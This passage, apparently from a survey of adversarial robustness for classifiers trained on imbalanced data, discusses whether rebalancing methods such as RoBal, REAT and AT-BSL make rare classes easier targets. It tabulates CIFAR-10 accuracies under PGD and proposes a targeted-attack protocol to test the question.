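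FAIR-TAT (Fair Targeted Adversarial Training) changes the attack's goal instead of its size, training on targeted adversarial examples in place of untargeted ones to make robustness more equal between classes. This could affect attacks into a rare class quite differently from logit adjustment. When a network trains on a picture of a dog that an attack has pushed towards "ship", but that is still labelled "dog", it learns to keep that part of the input space out of the ship region. If the attack targets rare classes as often as common ones, training should make rare classes harder to enter. Untargeted attacks seldom provide this training because few of their examples land in rare classes.

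### Attacks into the tail

The accuracy figures for all these methods measure only how often the classifier still labels a class's own images correctly under attack, so they can't show whether rebalancing made it easier to perturb other images into the rare classes.

The closest evidence comes from the labels that Li and colleagues recorded during training. RoBal put more adversarial examples in tail classes and fewer in medium-sized classes than REAT did. This fits the expectation that corrected tail classes receive more perturbed images. But the attacks were untargeted, and the totals include tail images whose labels the attack failed to change.

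The results of Zhang and colleagues also provide a rough limit. They report accuracy under PGD for all ten CIFAR-10 classes and for the eight smallest, which is enough to calculate it for the two largest. The table shows these accuracies at an imbalance ratio of 100, before and after adding RobustLT.

| Base method | Eight smallest classes | Two largest classes |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 10.9% → 13.7% | 82.4% → 81.2% |
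| REAT | 14.3% → 21.2% | 74.1% → 68.2% |
| RoBal | 18.5% → 26.9% | 71.3% → 65.4% |
| AT-BSL | 26.4% → 32.3% | 69.1% → 67.1% |

The smaller classes gained and the two largest lost in every case, including with the two base methods that the table omits. An image from one of the two largest classes can't be pushed into a tail class if it keeps its label under every allowed perturbation. Under plain adversarial training, PGD left about 18% of images from these two classes mislabelled, so at most about 18% could have been pushed into the tail, if PGD found nearly every perturbation that works. With AT-BSL and RobustLT together, this limit almost doubled to 33%, but the share that attacks could push into the tail may be much lower, because many of the mislabelled images may have moved between the two largest classes.

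A direct test would run targeted attacks on the same starting images before and after each correction:

1. Train networks on balanced data, on long-tailed data without correction, and on the same long-tailed data with each correction. Keep the total number of images equal and use several random starts.
2. Repeat the training with different classes in the tail. Cats, for example, are hard to recognise robustly even in balanced CIFAR-10, so a fixed order would mix the effect of rarity with that of the class itself.
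3. Choose test images from other classes that every network labels correctly, and attack each one with every tail class as the target.
4. Use several losses, rescaled logits and at least one attack without gradients, and count an image as reached if any attack produces the target.
5. Report success for each source and target over a range of budgets, together with the share of clean images that each network wrongly assigns to the target.

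Adjustment at prediction time is simpler to test, because the tester needs only one trained network and has only to vary τ. The true success rate for the rarest class can't fall as τ rises, so any measured fall would mean that the attack was weak. To test corrections made during training, the tester compares the corrected network with the balanced one. If attacks into a tail class succeed about as often on both, the correction has undone the effect of imbalance. A clearly higher rate on the corrected network would mean that the correction had moved the boundary too far.
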